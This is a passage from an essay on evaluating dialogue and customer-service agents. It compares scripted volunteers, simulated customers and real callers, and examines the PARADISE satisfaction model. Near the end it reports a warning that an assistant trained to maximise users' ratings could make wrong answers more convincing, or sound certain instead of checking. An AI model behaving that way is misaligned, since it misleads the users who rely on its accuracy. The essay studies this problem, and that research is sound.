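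Such a large improvement on paid work makes it unlikely that the models had learned only the form of customer-service tests. But in autumn 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 could pass 98% of the telecom tasks, the best agent on the index failed 97.5% of its projects. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on one kind of customer service and still be unable to do most other paid work.

The index's evaluators judge the finished work rather than the conversation, so an agent gets no credit for asking a client the right question, explaining a refusal or noticing that a customer has misunderstood. Its scores can't show which of the two explanations is correct, because laboratories may also have trained their models on work that resembles freelance projects.

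A laboratory could separate the explanations by training two copies of one model, one with customer-service tasks and one without, and testing both on a kind of service absent from the training of both. If the two did equally well, skill at booking would come from general training. If the copy trained on customer service did better, its lead would measure how much that training carries over to a new kind of service. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading models because they don't control the training data.

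## Whether scripted and simulated callers can stand in for people

Most of the scores discussed so far come from conversations in which the customer was a volunteer given a written travel problem, or a language model prompted with one, and had no real need for help. Defenders of such tests need to show that a system that does better with these customers will also do better with the public.

### What changes when the goal is borrowed

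Callers who are assigned a trip to book get the details from the evaluators and tend to repeat the evaluators' wording, as the Communicator callers did in 2000 when they read dates from a table. They lose nothing if the booking is wrong, and because they have no preferences beyond those in their instructions, they have no reason to turn down a flight that lands at midnight.

All of this makes the system's job easier, but assigning people goals can also lower its score. People forget or misread instructions for a trip they don't care about, and they can't answer sensible questions that the instructions don't cover, such as whether a nearby airport would do.

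The ATIS organisers ran into these problems in October 1992, when they tried out whole conversations with live volunteers. Hirschman and colleagues describe the design, in which four laboratories entered spoken systems and a fifth, Paramax, entered one that took typed input. Each laboratory proposed four travel problems with a known set of acceptable solutions, and NIST assembled two sets of four from these. At each site, eight volunteers each worked through four problems.

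The organisers couldn't rely on volunteers to complete the problems correctly. Some of the mistakes, such as failing to report what the instructions asked for, were faults of the test rather than the system, since a real traveller who needs a flight doesn't have to fill in an answer sheet.

The trial was also too small to rank the systems. Each had 32 conversations, so at completion rates near 70%, two systems would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Some of the problems were very hard for every system, so they did little to separate them. The logs still helped developers look for faults in how their systems handled dialogue, even though the volunteers didn't actually want the trips. The organisers hadn't quite expected the logs to be useful in this way.

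### Scripted and real trips in Communicator

Communicator allows a more direct comparison, because the same people called about both scripted trips and their own. Sanders and Le report that results for the two were similar in 2000.

This favours scripted tests, though the comparison had two weaknesses. Callers' own trips were ones they might want to take, but the reservations were simulated, so they still had little to lose. These trips also always came last, after callers had practised on seven other systems, and the practice may have affected the results. On the first call, which should have been among the easiest, callers apparently reported more success than the annotators did.

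In 2001, callers planned trips they intended to take. Walker and colleagues found that these calls took about as long as calls about scripted round trips and left callers about as satisfied. Calls about scripted trips with several legs took significantly longer and left callers less satisfied. At least on these two measures, only the simple scripts were a fair substitute for real trips.

The organisers had included complex trips to test the advanced conversation that DARPA wanted. They then found that real trips were rarely that complex, and conceded that the scenarios might not be representative of travel planning.

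Real calls are also an imperfect guide to what people want. Someone may have booked a three-city trip through a travel agent and used the experimental system for a simple return flight. If so, the real trips were simple partly because callers chose ones they thought the system could handle.

### Real passengers on a Pittsburgh bus line

Researchers got better evidence from a service that people used because they needed it. Let's Go, a telephone system built at Carnegie Mellon University, gave out bus times in Pittsburgh when the transport authority's call centre was closed. It started in March 2005 and had answered more than 130,000 calls by 2010. The system required two stops and a time to look up a bus, so the task was simpler than booking a trip.

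Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, tested the same version of Let's Go with recruited callers and real users. They first reviewed 15 earlier studies to see how laboratories usually ran such experiments. All but one gave people fixed tasks, most recruited students or colleagues, and only one used a market research company to find likely users.

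Following the usual method, Ai and colleagues recruited 39 native English speakers at the University of Pittsburgh, who called from a landline in the laboratory after two minutes of practice. Each had three trips to ask about, shown as maps and pictures so that the wording of the task wouldn't influence what they said. The researchers compared the 102 usable conversations with 200 calls that the public made over four days.

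The system completed 80.7% of the recruits' calls and 67% of the public's. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors if the calls are treated as independent, and somewhat less in practice because each recruit made several calls. One of the recruits' three trips required a change of bus, which the system wasn't designed to handle, so the gap might otherwise have been wider. Both completion rates are generous because they count any call in which the system collected enough information to give a result, even if it had misunderstood the caller.

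Recruits spoke faster, used more words per turn and took more turns per call than members of the public, who interrupted more, pressed more telephone keys and asked for help more often. When the system opened with "What can I do for you?", it picked up only background noise from 20% of the public, compared with 2% of recruits.

The two groups also wanted different things. Recruits usually began with a place, because their task was to get from one place to another. Most public callers began with a route number, and many already knew which bus they wanted and only needed to know when it was due. The evaluators' scenarios were reasonable but left out this kind of request, which was one of the main reasons people called the line.

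Ai and colleagues did find that the mix of questions, confirmations and answers differed little between recruits and the public, so recruits may be adequate for studying which question a system should ask next. They are less useful for designing a help message, because the public asked for help more often but also interrupted more, and so needed a shorter message.

### When the order of the systems changed

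Defenders of scripted tests see little problem with a difference in completion rates if every system's score falls by about the same amount. The Spoken Dialog Challenge, which Black and Eskenazi proposed in 2009, used the same bus line to test whether this happens.

Black, Burger and colleagues describe a two-stage trial in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*. In the first stage, dialogue researchers from around the world called four systems, using eight scenarios presented mainly as pictures. In the second, the three most stable systems answered calls from the public in two-day turns during July and August 2010, for 14 days each. Annotators judged every call by the same rules, which accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk or a bus within an hour of the requested time.

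| System | Completed, researchers | Completed, public | Word error rate, researchers | Word error rate, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 led System 4 by nearly 15 points when researchers called, but trailed it by 7 points when the public called. Each gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. A sponsor who chose between them on the scripted results would have picked the system that did worse with the public in Pittsburgh.

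Much of the change came from speech recognition. The two systems had almost the same word error rate with researchers, but with the public, System 3's rate rose twice as much as System 4's. Black and colleagues suggest that this had to do with how the systems asked their questions. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably kept the public's answers short and predictable. People who build dialogue systems may answer that way without such guidance.

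Calls from the public were also 17% to 28% shorter than the researchers' calls. Either the public had less patience or more of them gave up when the system misheard them. A few calls counted as failures may have ended because the bus arrived, which can't happen to a caller with an assigned goal.

The challenge doesn't isolate the effect of giving callers someone else's goal, because the two groups of callers also differed in their telephones, their surroundings and their knowledge of both Pittsburgh and dialogue systems. Scripted calls from a better sample of recruits, such as local bus passengers calling from the street, might have ranked the systems correctly. The scripted stage did identify a weak system. System 2 completed only about 38% of its calls and, partly for that reason, never went live. Scripted calls may be more reliable for screening out poor systems than for choosing among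 good ones.

### How a simulated customer works

A user simulator replaces the volunteer with a program. The simplest kind stores the goal as a list of slots and follows rules, such as supplying the date when the system asks for one and saying no when the system confirms the wrong city. A developer has to write these rules, so the simulated customer behaves just as the developer expected.

Statistical simulators choose replies according to probabilities. *A Comparison between Dialog Corpora Acquired with Real and Simulated Users* (Griol, Callejas and López-Cózar, 2009) tested one that based each answer on the customer's earlier turns, the system's last turn and the goal of the conversation. At the time, most simulators produced only the type of reply, such as "gives a destination", rather than speech. Ai and colleagues thought that recruits' calls might be good enough for training such a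 simulator, because the mix of reply types had been so similar, but doubted that they would prepare a system for interruptions.

Since 2024, the simulated customer has usually been a language model with a hidden goal, as in the τ-bench tests of Yao and colleagues. Nobody has to write rules for each new task, and the wording varies from one run to the next. But the model may fail to follow its instructions, and such mistakes spoiled some airline conversations in τ²-bench.

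### People and simulators on the same tasks

In 2026, two groups put people in the simulator's place on τ-bench while keeping the agent and the scoring program unchanged.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three sets of conversations on all 165 of the benchmark's airline and retail tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer instead. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

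The models were easier customers partly because they volunteered more information. In one task, where the customer wants to return an air purifier, the person playing the customer needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message.

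| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because a program made them by matching words. But the differences are large and easy to see in the transcripts. When the agent pulled up the wrong reservation, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested a different booking to work on.

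Better language models weren't reliably better at playing a customer. Four smaller models that other researchers had trained for user simulation or humanlike conversation did no better. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

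*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent, using only retail tasks. It first changed only the model simulating the customer. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap is about three standard errors, judging by the variation between runs, and is larger than the gains developers often cite when they announce a new agent.

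They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a set of 18 tasks. To choose these, they had run each candidate task five times with a simulated customer and picked three for each number of passes from zero to five, so the agent's simulated success rate on this set is 50% by design. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, an average gap of only about 5 points.

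The gaps were larger for individual groups of tasks. On the three tasks that the agent had never passed with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of its conversations with Americans. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make the hardest tasks look harder than they are, but part of this gap is probably due to chance. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of these tasks may have been difficult but not impossible. The same effect would make the easiest tasks look too easy.

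Differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated average, but in only 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The difference between dialects remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI, while differences between countries were not significant. The simulated customer therefore seems to represent some groups much better than others.

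The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of failures and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the agent was to blame in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping people who misunderstand or leave things out.

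The human volunteers in both studies were also playing a role. Someone exchanging their own luggage doesn't need an instruction sheet to remember which colour they want, so some of the volunteers' errors probably came from having assigned goals, like the errors of the ATIS volunteers in 1992. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which the volunteer had played the part badly, which would remove some of these errors but also make the remaining volunteers more careful than the average customer. Both studies measure how much a simulator differs from a person following a script. They don't measure how much that person differs from a real customer, and on the Pittsburgh bus line that difference was considerable.

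Neither study can show whether simulated customers and people would rank agents in the same order, because the people in each study talked to only one agent. The order would stay the same if polite and forthcoming customers raised every agent's score by 10 points, but it could change if some agents cope much better than others with terse messages such as "Daiki Johnson 80273".

Instructing the simulator to act more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling it to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues gave broader instructions on 50 tasks, asking it to disclose information gradually, vary its tone, and express doubt and frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% people produced on those tasks. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the simulated success rates matched the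 human ones less well than before.

### What speech changes

τ-bench conversations are typed, whereas many customers phone. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, turned 278 of the later benchmark's tasks into simulated calls. A language model writes what the caller will say, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud in one of several voices. The software then adds street noise, coughs and the distortion of a telephone line. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, a language model also decides whether the caller should interrupt.

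Voice agents passed far fewer tasks than text agents, as Sierra had reported when it released the test. The retail tasks, where Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time, gave a more useful result for judging simulators.

| Retail tasks passed | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American voice, quiet line | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
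| With interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

The Google and xAI agents scored about the same when the caller had a clear voice and a quiet line. xAI's agent was 14 points behind when accents varied and 19 points ahead when there were interruptions. The design of the simulated caller can therefore determine which agent looks better, even if the tasks stay the same. Ray and colleagues treat the accent results as only indicative because the accents came from synthetic voices.

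Two annotators reviewed 91 failed calls and traced the first serious error to the simulated caller in 14 of them and to the agent in the other 77. The calls came from tasks on which voice agents did unusually badly compared with text agents, or were unusually sensitive to noise, so the proportion may differ on other tasks.

The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's words instead of listening to them, so it can't mishear them as a person might. A simulator in place of the Communicator caller from Duluth would have seen the word "Toulouse" and could have objected at once. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that their caller is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory. In the 2010 challenge, by contrast, the public spent less time on the line than the researchers did.

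Benchmarks can avoid artificial voices by using recordings of people. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests voice agents on recorded human speech, including hesitations, and lists callers' self-corrections among the most consistent causes of failure. But a recording can't react to what the agent says, which is why the ATIS organisers wanted live volunteers.

### The case for simulators

Simulators are much cheaper than people. Seshadri and colleagues allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, or about 9 to 10 minutes each. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight conversations per task, so testing one agent on the 165 tasks of τ-bench would take 1,320 conversations and roughly 200 hours of people's time. The team would also need a different person for each attempt at a task, because nobody can make the same request eight times as though it were new.

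Speech tests need even more conversations. Volunteers attempted 160 problems in the entire October 1992 trial, while *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agents in 3,825 simulated conversations, totalling more than 350 hours, on subjects from banking and travel to finding one's way on foot. The best agent passed 49%. The paper measured how well the simulated callers kept to their goals but didn't adjust the scores when a caller strayed.

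Scale also makes it possible to track rapid progress. Sierra's *τ-voice*, an update on its benchmark, reports that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, with more than half of the gain coming in about two months. It would have been hard to track such rapid change with field trials like the one in Pittsburgh, which took two months to compare three systems.

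Repeatability is perhaps a better argument for simulated callers than cost is. Ray and colleagues could play the same noise at the same moment to every agent, and change the caller's accent while keeping the task the same. Researchers can't do that with people, who differ in much more than accent. In the Pittsburgh studies, nobody could separate the effects of borrowed goals from those of noise and expertise. With a simulator, researchers can at least vary noise and patience separately, though the language models will still word things differently from run to run.

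This repeatability may not last, because companies withdraw old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which appeared in the original τ-bench paper, but it was unavailable after October 2025. Switching to a newer model for the simulated customer could move an agent's score by several points even if the agent hasn't changed. The Communicator organisers had the same difficulty when they changed the callers between 2000 and 2001.

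Zhou and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Researchers would use simulated customers to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking is the same. This would be feasible because, at success rates near 65%, a 10-point difference between two agents is statistically significant with about 175 conversations each, which would take about 27 hours of people's time per agent.

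## Whether finishing the task is what users value

Tests with simulated customers score only whether the agent completed the task, because a program that plays a customer has no real opinion of the service. PARADISE, a method from AT&T's research laboratory, is the best-known attempt to measure how closely people's satisfaction follows task completion. The Communicator organisers later applied it to their own calls.

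### How PARADISE combines success and cost

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) starts from a comparison between two Italian train-timetable systems. Each misheard a caller who wanted to go from Torino to Milano. One asked, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" The other asked what time the caller wanted to leave Merano. The first system, which asked for explicit confirmation, succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and nobody could tell whether the extra success was worth the extra time.

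PARADISE first describes the task as a table of slots and their possible values. A simplified train enquiry has four slots: departure city, arrival city, morning or evening, and departure time. The evaluators write a key for each scenario (Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m.) and compare it with the values the caller and the system had settled on by the end. The table doesn't record how they reached those values, so two systems with different styles can share a key. Walker, Litman and colleagues point out in a companion paper, *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, that such systems can't share reference answers of the ATIS kind, because one may reply to a query with a list and another with a question.

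The measure of success is kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

Kappa is (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of values that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. It is 0 for a system that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. Correcting for chance was meant to make scores on different tasks comparable. Suppose two systems each get 80% of their values right. One has to tell morning from evening, which a guess gets right half the time, so its kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. The other has to identify one of four equally common cities, which a guess gets right a quarter of the time, so its kappa is (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.73.

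Kappa depends on how evaluators calculate chance agreement, P(E). In the paper's made-up results for 100 calls to each train system, the explicit system gets 79.5% of values right and the implicit one 59%. Pooling all four slots gives a P(E) of 7.9% and kappas of 0.78 and 0.56. But pooling counts a city as a possible guess for the time slot, which inflates kappa, according to a footnote in the paper. If guesses are limited to values that fit each slot, P(E) is about 32% and the kappas fall to 0.70 and 0.40.

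Costs are anything users would want less of, such as turns, seconds or repairs (utterances spent on correcting a misunderstanding). Because these have different units, PARADISE converts each measure to a number of standard deviations above or below its average, written N(x). Performance is then

performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where each cᵢ is a cost and wᵢ its weight. The evaluators don't choose the weights. They ask callers to rate their satisfaction, then use linear regression to find the values of α and wᵢ that best predict the ratings.

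The regression, run on data for 16 invented callers, eight per system, weights kappa at 0.40 and repairs at 0.78. It excludes the number of utterances because that nearly duplicates the number of repairs.

| | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average number of repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| N(κ) | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| N(repairs) | 0.69 | −0.69 |
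| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The explicit system's score is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. It scores lower than the other system despite being more accurate, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

Once developers know the weights, they can predict satisfaction from the logs and stop collecting ratings, which would suit defenders of automatically scored tests. But because the formula adds its terms, a system can make up for failing the task by doing well on the other terms. With these weights, about 13 fewer repairs would compensate for a fall in kappa from 1.0 to 0.3, a trade that few travellers would accept. Walker and colleagues said that later data might require a more complicated formula. They also acknowledged that kappa gives no extra credit for suggesting an express train over a slow one, and urged caution in applying one system's weights to another.

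### What the Communicator models explained

The Communicator organisers, Walker among them, fitted a PARADISE model to each year's calls. Walker and colleagues report these weights:

| Factor | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Sentence recognition | 0.21 (accuracy) | −0.17 (errors) |
| Duration of the task | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.14 | 0.41 |
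| Caller and system speaking at once | – | −0.15 |
| Words per caller's turn | – | 0.04 |
| Variance in satisfaction explained | 38% | 27% |

A model that explains 27% of the variance is a poor substitute for asking callers for their ratings. Its typical error in predicting a rating is only about 15% smaller than if it predicted the average for everyone. For the 2000 model, the reduction is about 21%. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that PARADISE explained 55% of the variance for TOOT, an earlier train-information system. The organisers attributed the poorer fit in 2001 to the greater variety of tasks and callers.

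Completion had the largest weight in 2000 but came third in 2001, behind duration and the length of the system's turns. The organisers suggest that duration mattered more because completion had improved. This makes statistical sense, since completion can't explain differences in satisfaction between calls that all succeed, however much callers care about it. The smaller weight therefore doesn't show that callers valued completion less than before.

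The weight on longer system turns is odd, because few callers want a machine to talk more. The likely reason is that the systems normally read back the whole itinerary after a completed booking. If a system speaks ten times at 12 words each, its average turn is 12 words when the caller gives up, but about 18 when the booking succeeds and the system adds an 80-word itinerary. Long turns were a sign of success, so a designer would gain nothing by making every prompt longer. Sanders and Le left turn length out of their model of completion because they thought including it would be circular.

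Walker and colleagues report in their comparison of the 2001 systems that when the organisers removed turn length from the analysis, completion became the most important factor and the variance explained fell from 27% to 19%. The change in the factors' ranking between the years therefore depends partly on which overlapping measures the analysts included. The fall to 19% also suggests that the readback carried information that the rough three-level completion score lacked.

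### Completed trips and reluctant callers

Sanders and Le used one statement from the questionnaire to measure satisfaction: "I would like to use this system regularly." For each response to it, they report the share of calls that annotators judged complete.

| Response | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| Completely disagree | 61% |
| Disagree | 74% |
| Neutral | 81% |
| Agree | 88% |
| Completely agree | 93% |

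Callers were clearly more willing to use the system again after completing their task. Yet most of those who rejected the idea most firmly had also just completed theirs. In 2001, the average response on the scale from 1 to 5 was 2.99 after a completed call, which is neutral, and 2.02 after a failed one. Completing the task made callers less reluctant to return but didn't give them much reason to.

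The ranking of the systems also changed. System 6, which couldn't book cars or hotels, scored significantly higher on the five-statement total than System 3, one of the four best at completing the task, and did not differ significantly from the other three. Most callers to System 6 got a flight, which was often all they needed. System 3 also misrecognised at least one word in about 40% of its callers' utterances, the highest rate of the eight systems.

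### Higher satisfaction but less willingness to return

The two published comparisons of satisfaction in 2000 and 2001 seem to conflict. The organisers reported that the total score on the five statements rose for both domestic and international round trips. Sanders and Le found that, on calls with word error rates up to 30%, callers were significantly less willing to use the systems regularly in 2001, although task completion had risen at equal error rates. About three quarters of the 2001 calls were in that range. At higher error rates the two years were about equal, and Sanders and Le describe responses over the range from 2% to 55% as "more or less equivalent".

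The two analyses used different measures. Sanders and Le rejected the total because some of its statements don't measure satisfaction. They thought a system behaving as expected was a cause of satisfaction rather than a part of it. They also couldn't interpret the statement about how easy the system was to understand, which was apparently meant to rate the synthetic voice. Callers who used one system repeatedly should have given its voice much the same rating each time, but they didn't.

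The total can also rise while willingness falls. If willingness drops by 0.3 points and the other four ratings rise by 0.1 each, the total rises by 0.1. Instructions on the laboratories' web pages could have had this effect by teaching callers what to say without making the service more attractive. However, willingness and the total were strongly correlated in 2000, so the choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation.

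The two analyses also covered different trips. The organisers compared round trips with round trips, whereas Sanders and Le combined all calls, and over a quarter of those in 2001 concerned complex trips, which callers liked less. However, Sanders and Le found no significant differences in willingness between scenarios, although with only about 90 calls per scenario in 2001, they could have missed a modest difference.

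The callers of 2001 were frequent travellers, who presumably had a usual way of booking to compare with the system. For many callers in 2000, regular use may have been hypothetical. Möller and Ward (2008), in *A Framework for Model-based Evaluation of Spoken Dialog Systems*, argue that frequent users may find even a smooth and sophisticated system unacceptable because they just want to get the job done quickly. But frequent travellers also made the round-trip calls on which satisfaction rose, so their higher standards can't explain both findings unless they mainly affected answers to the question about regular use.

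Repeated use of one system would better explain both findings. Callers made the scripted round trips at the start of the ten-call schedule, when the system was still new to them. The results from Sanders and Le include later calls, by which time a traveller might have corrected the same city name six times. In 2000, everyone answered after a single call to each system. If willingness fades with use, it would be high in early calls and lower across the whole set. Dissatisfied callers may also have dropped out, hiding some of the decline.

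Neither analysis separates the ratings by how many calls the user had made, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the lower ratings are the better guide to usefulness, because they come from people who knew what regular use would be like.

### Problems with predicting satisfaction

Kate Hone and Robert Graham objected in 2000 that the PARADISE questionnaire was not based on theory or well-conducted research, and that adding up its ratings made sense only if every question measured the same thing. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, report this objection and point out a problem with the regression. When two predictors are closely correlated, small variations in the data can greatly change their weights, so analysts should drop one of them.

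Hajdinjak and Mihelič also applied the method to two experiments with a Slovenian weather service, involving 76 and 68 people. A hidden person did the speech understanding, which removed the usual recognition errors. In the first experiment this person also decided how to reply, while in the second a program did. The resulting models of satisfaction had no factor in common. Satisfaction in the first experiment depended mainly on how often the service said that it had no data. In the second, it depended on how often the program checked earlier information, how long the tasks took, and kappa.

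The models explained 58% and 26% of the variance after the researchers removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers, and 44% and 18% before. Hajdinjak and Mihelič think the weights probably differed because the dialogue was managed differently in each case. If so, the weights would be informative about each system, but developers would have to collect new ratings whenever they changed a system substantially, which PARADISE was meant to avoid.

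Möller and Ward reach a similar conclusion from later work. They say the model typically explains around 40 to 50% of the variance, even in the data used to fit it, and that it only sometimes works for predicting results on a different system. They also object that a linear model must treat fewer turns as always better or always worse, when a very short call can be as bad a sign as a very long one because the caller may have hung up.

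Task success remains a poor guide to user satisfaction even with better speech recognition, or with a person in place of the machine. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues (2011) studied conversations between librarians and library users. Task success and the effort the conversation took predicted satisfaction poorly on their own. Predictions improved when the researchers also counted how often the two people talked over each other in parts of the conversation unrelated to the task. They took this overlap as a sign of rapport, which a database check would not measure.

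*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a statistical model that predicted task success with 94.7% accuracy but satisfaction with only 34.4%, possibly because people form their opinion from a few moments in a conversation. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that a rating for the whole conversation can hide the turns that decided it, and collects users' feedback on the individual replies they received.

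### When users approve of wrong answers

These results support having users judge systems, since they show that task completion misses much of what users care about. But a study of a language-model assistant shows that users' approval can be poor evidence that an answer is correct.

In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot to check whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. For each requirement, Copilot had to judge how well the program satisfied it, give reasons and point to the relevant code. Two experts had prepared an answer key. After removing low-quality responses, the researchers had 34 conversations totaling 406 turns.

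| Part of the answer | Match with the experts (F1) | Programmers' average agreement, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| How well the program satisfies the requirement | 0.381 | 3.27 |
| Reasons | 0.520 | 3.31 |
| Location of the code | 0.203 | 3.34 |

Programmers agreed with the assistant 91 to 94% of the time, and they gave their highest rating to the part it got wrong most often. In one case, a programmer strongly agreed when the assistant cited a file that resets passwords for a requirement about procedures for creating them.

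The figure for reasons measures similarity to the experts' wording, so a sound argument in different words would score lower. The published F1 for code location can't be right, because it is higher than both the precision (0.151) and the recall (0.142), and F1 is their harmonic mean, which has to lie between them. But all three numbers are low, and the gap between accuracy and approval is too large for these faults to explain.

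The researchers then fitted a PARADISE model to 32 of the conversations. Satisfaction was higher when the assistant took the initiative, and lower when its replies were long and when it supplied information in more turns. In Communicator, by contrast, longer system turns had gone with higher satisfaction. The final model did not include task success, but this is weak evidence that correctness made no difference. Task success was the last factor the researchers eliminated, they had started with 21 possible factors, and 32 conversations are too few to detect a moderate effect.

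Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against training an assistant to maximise this formula, because that would make the assistant's wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate. A booking agent trained on customers' ratings might likewise learn to sound certain about a return date when it should check.

Most travellers can check a booking more easily than a programmer can check software against a privacy law. Someone who wanted Denver will usually notice a ticket to Detroit. But the caller in the invented Denver example heard the wrong return date and still said yes. Travellers are even less likely to notice an unnecessary baggage charge or a wrongly refused refund, because they would need to know the airline's rules, and they rely on the agent partly for that knowledge.

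Only users can say whether a call was tiresome or whether they would use the service again. The companion paper to *PARADISE* acknowledges that outside controlled experiments, judging success is also subjective. An answer key is most useful for catching errors that users haven't discovered and so can't mark down, but it doesn't show whether callers who completed their trips were reluctant to come back.

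Evaluators who record both whether the booking was correct and how the caller rated the conversation can look for calls where the two disagree. If a correct booking gets a low rating, the conversation may have gone badly, or the trip may have matched the written scenario but not what the traveller wanted. When a wrong booking gets a high rating, the caller probably missed an error that the system should have made easier to notice. A second rating after the trip would also help, because by then travellers may have discovered errors they missed during the call.
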